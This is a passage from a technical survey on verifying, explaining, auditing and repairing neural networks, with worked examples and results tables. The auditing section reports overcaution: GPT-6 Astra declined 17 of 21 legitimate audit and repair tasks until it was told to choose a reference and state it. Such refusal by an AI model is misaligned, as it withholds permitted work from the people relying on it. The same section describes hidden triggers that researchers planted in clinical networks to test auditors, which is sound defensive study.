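VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) describe in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turns the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action:

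1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the data and repeat, then keep the tree that earns the most reward.

Step 3 is needed because a small mistake by the tree can lead to states that the network never visited, where the tree would otherwise have no examples to follow. VIPER also samples a state more often when the network estimates that a wrong action there would greatly reduce future reward. For the cart that must not pass position 1, a wrong action at position 0.2 matters little, but the tree has to brake at the right moment near 0.85.

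A tree with 30 leaves gives a solver 30 cases to consider at each step, far fewer than the activation patterns of even a small network. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified game of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both trees earned as much reward as the networks they came from. The proofs cover only the trees, so the developer has to deploy the tree instead of the network. Ordinary trees compare one input at a time with a constant, so they can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. This causes the false alarms in the sketch, where N's alarm has the slanted boundary x1 + x2 = 1.5 near the corner of the square.

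*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searches for a policy in a small programming language instead. The user supplies a sketch of the policy, for example a choice between two steering formulas that depends on the car's position on the track. The search starts from a program that fits the sketch, tries small changes to its structure, tunes its constants, and keeps the version whose actions are closest to the network's. Like VIPER, it then adds states that the program itself reaches to those used for the comparison. On a racing simulator, the programs were slower than the network but steered more smoothly and transferred better to unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues also proved that small changes in the sensor readings cause only limited changes in steering, which is far weaker than proving that the car stays on the road.

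*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) keeps the network and adds a simple program as a fallback. The method fits the program to the network's actions and looks for a barrier that proves the program safe. If the proof covers only some of the starting states, counterexample-guided synthesis produces further programs for the rest. While the system runs, a shield uses the program as a backup controller to keep the state inside the barrier.

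The system from the previous section shows how little the program has to resemble the network. Its state follows x' = 0.5x + u, where the network sets u = 0.25·relu(x), and x must stay between −1 and 1. The closest program of the form u = θ·x, by average squared error, is u = 0.125x. It differs from the network by up to 0.125, but when the program is in control, the state follows x' = 0.625x and stays in range. Suppose the network is later retrained badly and outputs 0.7 at x = 0.8. The next state would be 1.1, so the shield uses the program's output of 0.1 instead, and x moves to 0.5. If the network is poor, the system remains safe, but the program sets u most of the time.

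### Recovering an algorithm from the weights

Imitation treats the network as a black box, but if the network has learned an exact algorithm, a developer may be able to recover it from the network's internal states. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind, which produced the addition program that Tegmark presented as evidence for provable safety. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They simplified each network, looked for a small set of points on which its hidden states gather, and gave these points whole-number or binary labels. This turns the network into a table of transitions between labels, and a search for a formula that reproduces the table gives a short Python program. The method worked on 32 of 62 tasks, and it fails when the hidden states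 do not fall into neat groups.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder because every position in the text can use information from every earlier one. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids this difficulty by restricting the transformer before training. Each part may read and write only variables with a finite list of values, so the trained weights convert directly into Python. This restriction is a template in the same sense as for monotone networks, and it cannot be applied to a transformer already trained in the usual way.

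### Compiling a rule into weights

The conversion also runs in the other direction. If s is a whole number, three ReLUs can test whether it equals k:

relu(s − k + 1) − 2·relu(s − k) + relu(s − k − 1).

This "bump" is 1 when s = k and 0 for every other whole number. Bumps are enough to build the Luhn check, which catches mistyped payment-card numbers. The check doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and requires the total to be a multiple of 10. Each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9, so the first layer can add the contributions into a total between 0 and 144. Fifteen bumps, one at each multiple of 10 from 0 to 140, add up to 1 for a valid number and 0 for an invalid one.

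Researchers have automated such constructions for decades. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1994 work that compiled rules into a network's initial weights and then trained it. The compiler Tracr (2023) turns programs in RASP, a small language designed for the purpose, into transformer weights. *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues) applies the sketch idea to networks. It leaves a subroutine such as "(a + b) mod p" as a hole and trains a second network to produce weights that fill it for whichever prime p the user asks for.

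### Language models as the compiler

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post in which a language model compiles descriptions in ordinary English into network weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) summarises the results. Starting from weights that were all zero, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote game-playing networks that played better than networks trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-6 Astra also repaired a failing policy for a simulated car in a single reply by changing 3.5% of the weights.

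The most widely reported experiment was on a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. According to ITHome's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights, and its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The original model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and Astra weakened a signal, present in two layers, that kept the repetition going. Changing 0.016% of the weights could not have added that much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, the best score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Astra worked without gradient descent, but it had a Python environment and up to 50 rounds of running the model on practice problems.

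Follow-up studies suggest that the language model first works out an ordinary program and then expresses it in weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested this on unpublished games whose rules were given to the language model. The networks it wrote handled new levels better than the same architectures did after training on the levels the language model had seen. But a single PPO update removed most of the written network's success, so training could not easily improve it further. The same study rebuilt 21 transformers that Takehi and colleagues had released for language tasks. In these, 99% of the weights were exactly zero and 95% of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two, a pattern that ordinary training does not produce. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also describes the models as compiling programs into weights. It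 asked them to write policies for three small Atari-style games, in one reply and without tools, either in Python or as the weights of a network with 600 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units.

Editing an existing network's weights is harder than writing a new network's weights from scratch. On the tasks in *WeightBench* (2026), language models could write working control policies from nothing, but were not precise enough to patch a fault or compress a large model without damaging other behaviour.

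### Certifying what the language model wrote

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether a solver or an exhaustive check could prove that a written network is right on every input, which a high score in a game does not show. The proof had to hold in the single-precision arithmetic that the network uses.

Single precision represents every whole number up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) exactly. Suppose a unit's weights and inputs are whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms it adds never total more than 2^24. Then no partial sum can exceed that limit, so no addition needs rounding and the order of the additions makes no difference. The same holds for multiples of a fixed binary fraction, such as 1/8. A proof about exact numbers therefore also applies to the deployed network, but only if the hardware keeps to single precision or better. Some graphics processors use a shorter format for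 matrix multiplication without warning, which removes the guarantee.

Running the network on every allowed input is now a valid proof, if the list of inputs is short enough. For longer lists, the structure of the weights reduces the work. There are 10^16 possible 16-digit card numbers, but the Luhn total takes only 145 values, so the check finished in a tenth of a second.

The first set of networks came from 15 specifications, with architectures fixed in advance. The table shows seven of them.

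| Task | Weights | Non-zero | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 8,840 | 626 | 327,680 | exact |
| Day of the week | 19,207 | 4,105 | all dates from 1600 to 2399 | exact after one fix |
| Luhn check | 31,298 | 21,360 | 10^16 card numbers | exact |
| Sudoku checker | 177,878 | 2,674 | all 9^81 filled grids | exact |
| Is the king in check? | 194,618 | 2,337 | boards with one white king, kings apart | exact |
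| US income tax, 2024 | 161 | 56 | incomes up to $2 million | within $1.90 |
| Shortest path | 177 | 11 | all graphs with edge lengths 1 to 5 | exact up to distance 4,096 |

Twelve networks passed as exact, and the tax network passed with an error bound. The remaining two decode noisy signals, where no answer is guaranteed to be correct. The day-of-week network originally had one wrong constant, a 4 instead of a 5, which shifted every answer by one day.

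A proof can reveal errors that tests miss, as the shortest-path network shows. The network stores 4,096 minus the distance for each point of the graph, with a minimum of zero, so it reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096. It passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted from the proof that, on a chain of edges of length 5, the first error would occur at the 820th point, where the distance is 4,100. In another experiment, they changed single weights in certified networks. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that broke a network.

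The 15 tasks were mostly familiar, so the model writing the weights might have remembered solutions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore generated 30 new specifications with random details, covering 10 check-digit schemes, 10 routing tables, 5 calendars and 5 tax schedules. For each one, a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Python program that sets the weights. It could not run the network, and only its first submission counted. All 25 networks for check digits, routing and calendars were exact. The five tax networks were off by at most 11 cents at every whole dollar in one test run, but none was exact to the cent. The proof could limit the error to a dollar, whatever the order of the additions, for only one of them. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, met the same standard on 23 of the 30 specifications, or 25 with more thinking time and the chance to run its code. It failed on nearly all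 the calendars.

These success rates are impressive for a first attempt, but they cover only four types of problem, and the prompt included a hint about how to build the check-digit networks. None of the certified networks was a transformer.

A network of the same design, trained on 10 million card numbers, did no better than chance on the Luhn check. Fifteen of the 16 digits give no information about whether a random number is valid, so learning part of the rule doesn't reduce the training error. Networks trained on Roman numerals up to 999 got every larger numeral wrong. But after Bhattacharjee and colleagues tuned the training, a network learned the Sudoku checker perfectly, and they withdrew an earlier claim that training could not do this.

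The bigger limitation is that every task in the study already had an exact rule, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler when the rule is used on its own. They suggest writing a network's weights from a rule for chips that run only networks, for models that combine learned and exact parts, and for test cases with a known answer. The proofs were easy because the writer chose whole-number weights and a simple structure. A pedestrian detector has neither, and there is no exact rule to compile into its weights.

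### Cheaper proofs about ordinary code

If a program can replace the network, the effort needed to prove things about programs matters more, and that effort fell sharply in 2026. It used to be very high. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this because their mistakes do little harm when a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

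Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs by its model Claude about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into specifications, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. One bug that came to light, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes, which explains why years of testing had missed it.

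EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but it could still compute the wrong answer.

"Does not crash" is a convenient specification because it is the same for almost every program. For anything more, somebody has to write down what the software should do, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, writing about the companies now entering this field. Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex, co-founded one of them. Language models can also help write specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications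 for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, although the benchmark's own check accepted only 81.3%. But these problems came with a clear description of the task.

For a system with a learned part, proofs that take less effort help mainly with the code around that part. A decision tree from VIPER, a runtime shield and a checker for Marabou's certificates are all ordinary programs, and so is the code that multiplies a network's weights by its inputs. A proof that this multiplication code never reads outside its memory would hold for any weights, including those of a network that fails to detect pedestrians.

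## Auditing the internal parts and decisions of a network

When no program can replace a trained network, an auditor has to examine the network itself. A solver can help answer questions about its decisions, such as whether a lender's network would have accepted a rejected woman if she were a man. It can also help the auditor examine the parts inside the network that produce a decision.

### Two people who differ in one attribute

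Individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get the same outcome. The query is therefore a search for such a pair with different outcomes. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a hiring network whose three inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience. The network accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same record, so these two applicants are a counterexample.

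A computer could check all 30 pairs in this example, but it couldn't check every pair for a network with continuous inputs. An ordinary robustness query doesn't help either, because one that covered all applicants at once would require the network to give everyone the same answer.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses an SMT solver, dividing the inputs into parts and simplifying the network separately for each. Kim and colleagues found that this method could certify only networks with up to 100 units. Their own method replaces the solver with interval bounds for each group and splits the inputs only where these bounds are inconclusive.

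To try this on N, suppose x2 is a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is whether the alarm sounds, which it does when N's output exceeds 1.5. Over the whole range of x1, both groups have outputs from 0 to 2, so the bounds are too loose to decide any case. Splitting the range at 0, 0.5 and 0.75 makes them tight enough to decide every case.

| Range of x1 | N if x2 = 0 | N if x2 = 1 | Result |
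|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | fair, both silent |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | fair, both silent |
| above 0.5, up to 0.75 | up to 1.5 | above 1.5 | unfair |
| above 0.75 | above 1.5 | above 1.5 | fair, both sound |

The alarm is fair on 87.5% of the range of x1. Kim and colleagues report such a percentage when a network is fair for only some inputs. The figure is a guaranteed minimum because undecided parts of the range don't count as fair. But it is a share of possible inputs, not of actual people, so the alarm would still treat most applicants unfairly if most had x1 between 0.5 and 0.75.

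An auditor can check a network's fairness for real people, one at a time. *NNV3* (2026) does this for two networks trained to predict income from the Adult Census data. When only the protected attribute could change, the verifier proved fairness for 87% to 89% of the people tested, in under a second each. The share fell when the other attributes could also vary slightly.

A network passes the basic query automatically if it never receives the protected attribute, even if it relies on a postcode that largely reveals a person's race. Group fairness, which compares different groups' probabilities of a good outcome, can expose this, but verifying it requires a probability distribution over people. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 method that bounds these probabilities using branch and bound. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025)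 adds that verification does not make an unfair network fairer.

### The inputs that fix a decision

A rejected applicant may also ask which facts led to the decision. A formal explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the decision, however the other features vary within a stated range. At (0.9, 0.2), N is 1.8 and the alarm sounds. If x1 stays at 0.9, N is at least 1.8 for every x2, so x1 alone is an explanation. At (0.6, 0.95), N is 1.55, and changing either input could stop the alarm, so the explanation needs both.

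*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual algorithm:

1. Start with every feature in the explanation.
2. Take one feature out and ask a verifier whether the decision can change when this feature and all those already removed vary.
3. If the decision can change, put the feature back. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

No feature can be dropped from the result, but a smaller explanation may still exist. Suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has either a high income or both large savings and a steady job. For an applicant with all three, the algorithm returns savings and job if it removes income first, but income alone if it removes savings first.

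Explaining a network's classification of an MNIST digit takes 784 queries, one for each pixel, and some may time out. When a query times out, the usual algorithm keeps that pixel in the explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows an example from a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, where the explanation covers so much of the image that it tells a person very little.

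They therefore separate the pixels where the verifier found a change of label from those where it timed out. On the same digit, the first group covered only a small area and suggested how the digit could turn into another. Their tool also tests pixels in batches and reuses the splits from earlier queries, since successive queries differ very little.

*FAME* (2026) uses quick bounds instead of complete checks. It reports explanations for a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a deep image classifier with connections that skip layers. These explanations may include features that a complete verifier could remove, so the paper also estimates how far they are from minimal.

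These networks are far larger than the 100 units that Biswas and Rajan's method could handle, mainly because an explanation covers limited changes to one image, while a fairness proof for the whole input range has to cover every possible applicant.

### Circuits that provably match the network

An explanation of this kind identifies inputs but not the parts of the network that use them. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections claimed to produce a given behaviour. Where x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, the difference x1 − x2 is never positive, so N's second unit is always off and N = relu(x1 + x2). The first unit alone is therefore an exact circuit on this quarter of the square. It is not exact everywhere, because at (1, 0) it gives 1 while N is 2.

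The claim also depends on what replaces the missing unit, a choice researchers call patching. Replacing the second unit with zero gives an exact match here. Replacing it with its average output over the whole square, 1/3, is also common, but would make the circuit wrong by 1/3 throughout the quarter.

Most methods for finding circuits compare the circuit with the network on a sample of inputs. Suppose we extend the region to x1 ≤ 0.01. The second unit then turns on in a triangle that covers about one part in 20,000 of the region. A test with 1,000 random inputs would miss the triangle about 95% of the time, and the circuit would look exact. A solver would return a counterexample such as (0.01, 0).

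Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to search for circuits. They certify two properties, each relative to a set of reference inputs such as test images:

- Input robustness: for every input within ε of a reference input, the outputs of the circuit and the network differ by at most δ, with the missing parts held at fixed values.
- Patching robustness: at the reference inputs, the outputs still differ by at most δ if the missing parts take any values that they could have for some input in a continuous region.

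The method checks either property by joining the circuit and the network into one larger network and bounding the difference between their outputs. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It makes a removal permanent only if α,β-CROWN proves that the property still holds.

The table compares this with the same search using sampled inputs. The components are single units for MNIST; for the other tasks, they are convolutional filters, which scan an image for a pattern. The third and fifth columns give the average number of components in a circuit.

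| Task | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole region | Size, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits hold on the whole region, because the search rejects any that don't. They are only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled circuits, so the sampled ones usually failed because they lacked a few components. But the certified search took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues' circuits found with zero or average patching held in 33% to 63% of cases.

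A search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. The network relu(x) − relu(x) + x returns x, and for x between 0 and 1, removing any one of its three terms changes the output. The search would therefore keep all three, although the last term alone is an exact circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They show that this condition holds when both properties are certified together, the patching region contains the input region, and the values of different components can occur in any combination. The last requirement is strong, and N does not meet it, because each of its units can output 2 but they never do so at the same input.

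Under the same condition, they can also look for the smallest circuit. They collect small groups of components whose removal breaks the match. Every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each group, which sets a minimum circuit size. Some of the circuits from the one-at-a-time search had this size, so they were the smallest possible.

These certificates cover only the regions around selected images. They show that two outputs agree, but not what the circuit computes, so someone still has to work out what the 19 filters do together.

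### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can help people shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with small transformers trained to read four integers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The aim is to prove a lower bound on the share of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs that a given model answers correctly.

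The models have a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. For example, 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40 and about 12 times as much as 39. The model then copies whatever gets the most attention.

A proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a general argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on 151 trained models, including these:

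| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the model's parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with an averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on attention computing an average. If the model is right when the remaining positions all hold 12 and when they all hold 7, it is also right when they hold a mixture of the two. The proof therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number (where the model produces its answer) and one other. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of these three numbers, each in a few arrangements. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers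 the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

Shorter proofs have to bound parts of the model separately. This loses accuracy because the worst cases of two parts may never occur together, which is also why interval arithmetic gave N ≤ 4. The averaging trick recovers some of the loss. Suppose we need the minimum of −y + (y + 0.1z), where y and z lie between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0, but the two terms have separate minima of −1 and 0, which add up to −1. The average of the second term over z is y + 0.05. If we move this average into the first term, the y's cancel and leave 0.05. The second term becomes 0.1z − 0.05, which has a minimum of −0.05, so the separate minima now add up to the true minimum of 0.

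The trick relies on the observation that the second term depends mostly on y. In general, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and that a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds at the same length. A vague or mistaken account of how the model works will not produce a short proof with a tight bound, so the length and tightness of a proof can serve as a test of an explanation.

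Small unexplained errors limit this approach. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can replace the product with this pattern and lose little. To reduce the computation further, Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying. The proof then had to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way, and the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large to prove anything useful.

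If a sum has 64 terms, each with an error of up to 0.01, the total error could be as large as 0.64, but it is typically about 0.08 if the errors have random signs. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it includes a reason why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason. The problem is likely to get worse in deeper networks, because each layer can amplify the errors of the one before. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but the result would no longer be a proof.

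Gross and colleagues also applied their proofs to 604 more models with different input lengths. None of their models had the ReLU-type layers or normalisation steps found in ordinary language models. Hadad and colleagues cite later theoretical work that applies proof theory and abstract interpretation to learned circuits, but their own certificates are for image networks, not transformers.

### Language models as auditors

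Reverse-engineering even a small model takes people a long time. In November 2026, after the first reports of weight-space programming, two groups tested whether a language model could audit small clinical networks.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each request has eight inputs, and four written rules determine whether a physicist must review it. One rule, for example, applies when the requested dose to the tumour exceeds the maximum dose allowed. They planted flaws through the training data. In 12 networks, one rule applied during training only when another did too, so the network never learned it separately. In three networks, the threshold for the spinal cord was off by 3 gray, a unit of radiation dose. Three more had a hidden trigger that sent certain faulty requests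 straight to automated planning.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights, with no tools or data. It found all 15 flaws of the first two kinds but only one of the three triggers. It repaired all 16 networks in which it found the flaw, changing a median of 3 of the 433 weights and biases. Fourteen of these repairs broke no correct decision in the tests. Retraining on correctly labelled requests repaired every network, including all three with triggers, but changed almost every weight.

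Simpler methods found the same flaws faster. A network that ignores a rule has small weights on that rule's inputs, and a one-line statistic based on those weights identified the missing rule in every case. Checking all 21 networks in the main test against a coded version of the rules took 0.4 seconds and separated the flawed networks from the healthy ones.

Opus 5.5 was much less reliable on healthy networks. It cleared two of five without prompting and a third only when the researchers demanded an answer. It wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth, where its proposed edit broke 2,018 correct decisions, and reached no verdict on the fifth. For an audit before clinical use, this weakness is more serious than missing a trigger, because most of the networks submitted may be healthy.

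Some repairs also failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which a proof about exact real numbers would not have revealed. A common 16-bit format has no numbers above 65,504, and several edits used weights between 100,000 and 20 million. In most of these networks, the score became undefined for every request. An undefined score does not count as positive, so these networks sent every request to automated planning, including those a physicist should have seen.

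Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, studied networks that predict the risk of death for simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Working from the weights alone, GPT-6 Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found a planted threshold in all three runs, but an interaction between two inputs in only one of three.

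With a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. For example, it wrote that nobody can call a group's predicted risk distorted without a reference to compare it with. This is correct, but an auditor is expected to choose a reasonable reference. When Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling Astra to make such choices and state them, it declined none of 24 tasks.

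A tool for running calculations helped Astra far more than the weights did. With the tool, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. Astra did equally well when the tool gave only the network's predictions. Another network was trained on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, and Astra identified this group in all six runs. A script that searched possible groups also found it, in under a second, but put the age cutoff at 70 instead of 65.

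Repairs were less successful. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the log-odds of death (a measure of risk) by exactly 1.6 for this group and leave everyone else unchanged. In three runs without a stated tolerance, it added 0.8 for every patient. The network's output is continuous in age, so it cannot jump by 1.6 at a patient's 65th birthday. Adding 0.8 everywhere minimizes the largest error, but it is useless as a repair. With the calculation tool and a tolerance, Astra raised the group's log-odds by about 1.49, but also changed other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average. A script did slightly better on both measures.

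Neither study proved anything about a network's behaviour on all inputs. Nusrat and Nusrat tested each claim and repair on about 420,000 sampled requests, and searched about 20 million more for decisions that each successful repair had broken. Liu and Yang compared Astra's descriptions with the networks on 5,000 sampled patients and at 65 fixed locations. Their script's "exhaustive" search covered every group that could be defined by up to three yes-or-no conditions and an age limit, not every patient. Only simpler facts, such as how many weights an edit changed, were certain.

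A solver could have checked the radiotherapy networks against their whole specification with six queries, because the four rules are linear inequalities. Four queries would each search for a request that meets one of the rules but goes to automated planning. The other two would search for a request that meets no rule but goes to a physicist. This takes two queries because the rule about the jaw has two conditions, and a request can fail either one. The main networks have 32 ReLUs, about a tenth as many as an ACAS Xu network. Nusrat and Nusrat expect that a complete verifier would do better than the language model at this size, but they did not try one.

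The solver's results would also have contradicted some of the study's labels. Four of the five "healthy" networks made between one and seven errors in the tests, even after the researchers excluded requests close to a threshold. The language model had to decide whether a network follows the rules for every request, so "violated" is the correct answer for these four.

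## Repairing weights under a specification

A counterexample proves that a network is faulty but doesn't show which weights to change. Suppose N's output must never exceed 1.8. N reaches 2, so it needs a repair. A simple template puts a weight on each unit:

N′(x1, x2) = a·relu(x1 + x2) + b·relu(x1 − x2).

For any a and b, N′ is linear on each of the four triangles, and a linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner, so only the triangles' five distinct corners need checking. At (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), both units output 0, so N′ is 0 whatever the weights are. At (1, 1), the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so the constraint is 2a ≤ 1.8. At (1, −1), the constraint is 2b ≤ 1.8. The smallest change that satisfies both sets a = b = 0.9.

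The repaired network's output is 0.9 times the old one, so every positive output falls by a tenth. The repair changes the output on 75% of the square, although only about 5% of it violated the specification. The alarm sounds when the output is above 1.5, which now happens only where the old output was above 1.67, so more than a third of the area that used to trigger it no longer does. Researchers call this loss of previously correct behaviour drawdown. Clipping the output at 1.8 would not have affected the alarm, but for many faults, such as a wrong label on a photograph, there is no such limit to clip at.

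The developer can add constraints that keep the alarm on at particular inputs. At (0.76, 0), where N is 1.52, this requires a + b to exceed 1.97. The other constraints limit a + b to 1.8, so the solver finds that no values satisfy them all.

### Making one layer a linear program

Solving for a and b is easy because no ReLU comes after them. First-layer weights are harder. Suppose the first unit becomes relu(w·x1 + x2). At the input (0.5, −0.45), it outputs relu(0.5·w − 0.45), which is zero until w passes 0.9 and then rises. The solver has to handle both cases, and the cases multiply with the number of units and inputs.

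*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids these cases by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which units are on. The second copy computes the values they pass along, and a repair changes only this copy. At (0.5, −0.45), the original first unit is on because 0.5 − 0.45 is positive, so the second copy passes along 0.5·w − 0.45 for every w, even when the result is negative. With the on/off states fixed, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer. Finding the smallest change to that layer that meets the specification is then a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the two-copy network can meet the specification.

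The linear regions also stay where they were. To cover every input in a shape, the method imposes the constraints at the corners of each linear region inside the shape. It has to constrain a shared corner once for each region, because the repaired network's output can jump at the boundary. For example, giving x1 the weight 0.8 in both units also keeps N's output at or below 1.8, but next to (1, −1), the output is about 1.6 on one side of the diagonal and 1.8 on the other.

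Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three faulty networks:

- SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs from nine classes but on only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. The repair had to correct all 752.
- An MNIST network was right on 96.5% of clean digits and about 20% of foggy ones. The repair had to cover 100 lines, each running from a clean image to its foggy version and containing every amount of fog in between.
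- An ACAS Xu network violated property 8. The repair had to cover ten flat, two-dimensional slices of the property's input range.

In the table, drawdown is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on inputs unlike those used in the repair. The next column gives the accuracy gained on similar inputs that were not used in the repair.

| Task | Method | Drawdown | Gain on similar inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
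| Photographs | provable repair, best layer | 5.3 | – | 8 min |
| Photographs | fine-tuning, two settings | 13.4 and 15.4 | – | 153 and 82 min |
| Foggy digits | provable repair, layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 min |
| Foggy digits | provable repair, layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Foggy digits | fine-tuning, two settings | 3.2 and 31.4 | 60.0 and 37.7 | 1.6 and 3.1 s |
| ACAS Xu | provable repair, last layer | 0 | 94.7 | 21 s |
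| ACAS Xu | fine-tuning | 11.9 | 96 | stopped after 78 min |

Provable repair corrected everything it was given in all three tasks, but on the photographs it succeeded on only seven of the ten layers. It proved that two could not be repaired and ran out of time on the other. The table's figure is for the layer with the least drawdown, and trying all ten in turn took over four hours. On the digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on new foggy images, at about the same drawdown and in far less time. But fine-tuning gave no guarantee for the points between its samples, and poorly chosen settings made it much worse.

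The repaired ACAS Xu network still violates property 8. It gave a forbidden advisory on 290 of 5,466 other counterexamples, because the proof covers only the ten two-dimensional slices and the property covers a five-dimensional input region. Sotoudeh and Thakur used slices because the available methods for listing a network's linear regions could handle only two dimensions at this size. Property 8 also allows either of two advisories, and a linear program cannot express "or", so they required whichever advisory already scored higher at each corner.

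### Patches confined to the faulty region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that the two-copy network is no longer continuous. They also point out that a small change to the weights can alter outputs far from the fault. Their method, REASSURE, keeps the old weights and adds a patch network that acts almost only in the faulty linear region. They illustrate it on a network much like N:

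f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) + relu(2·x1 − x2).

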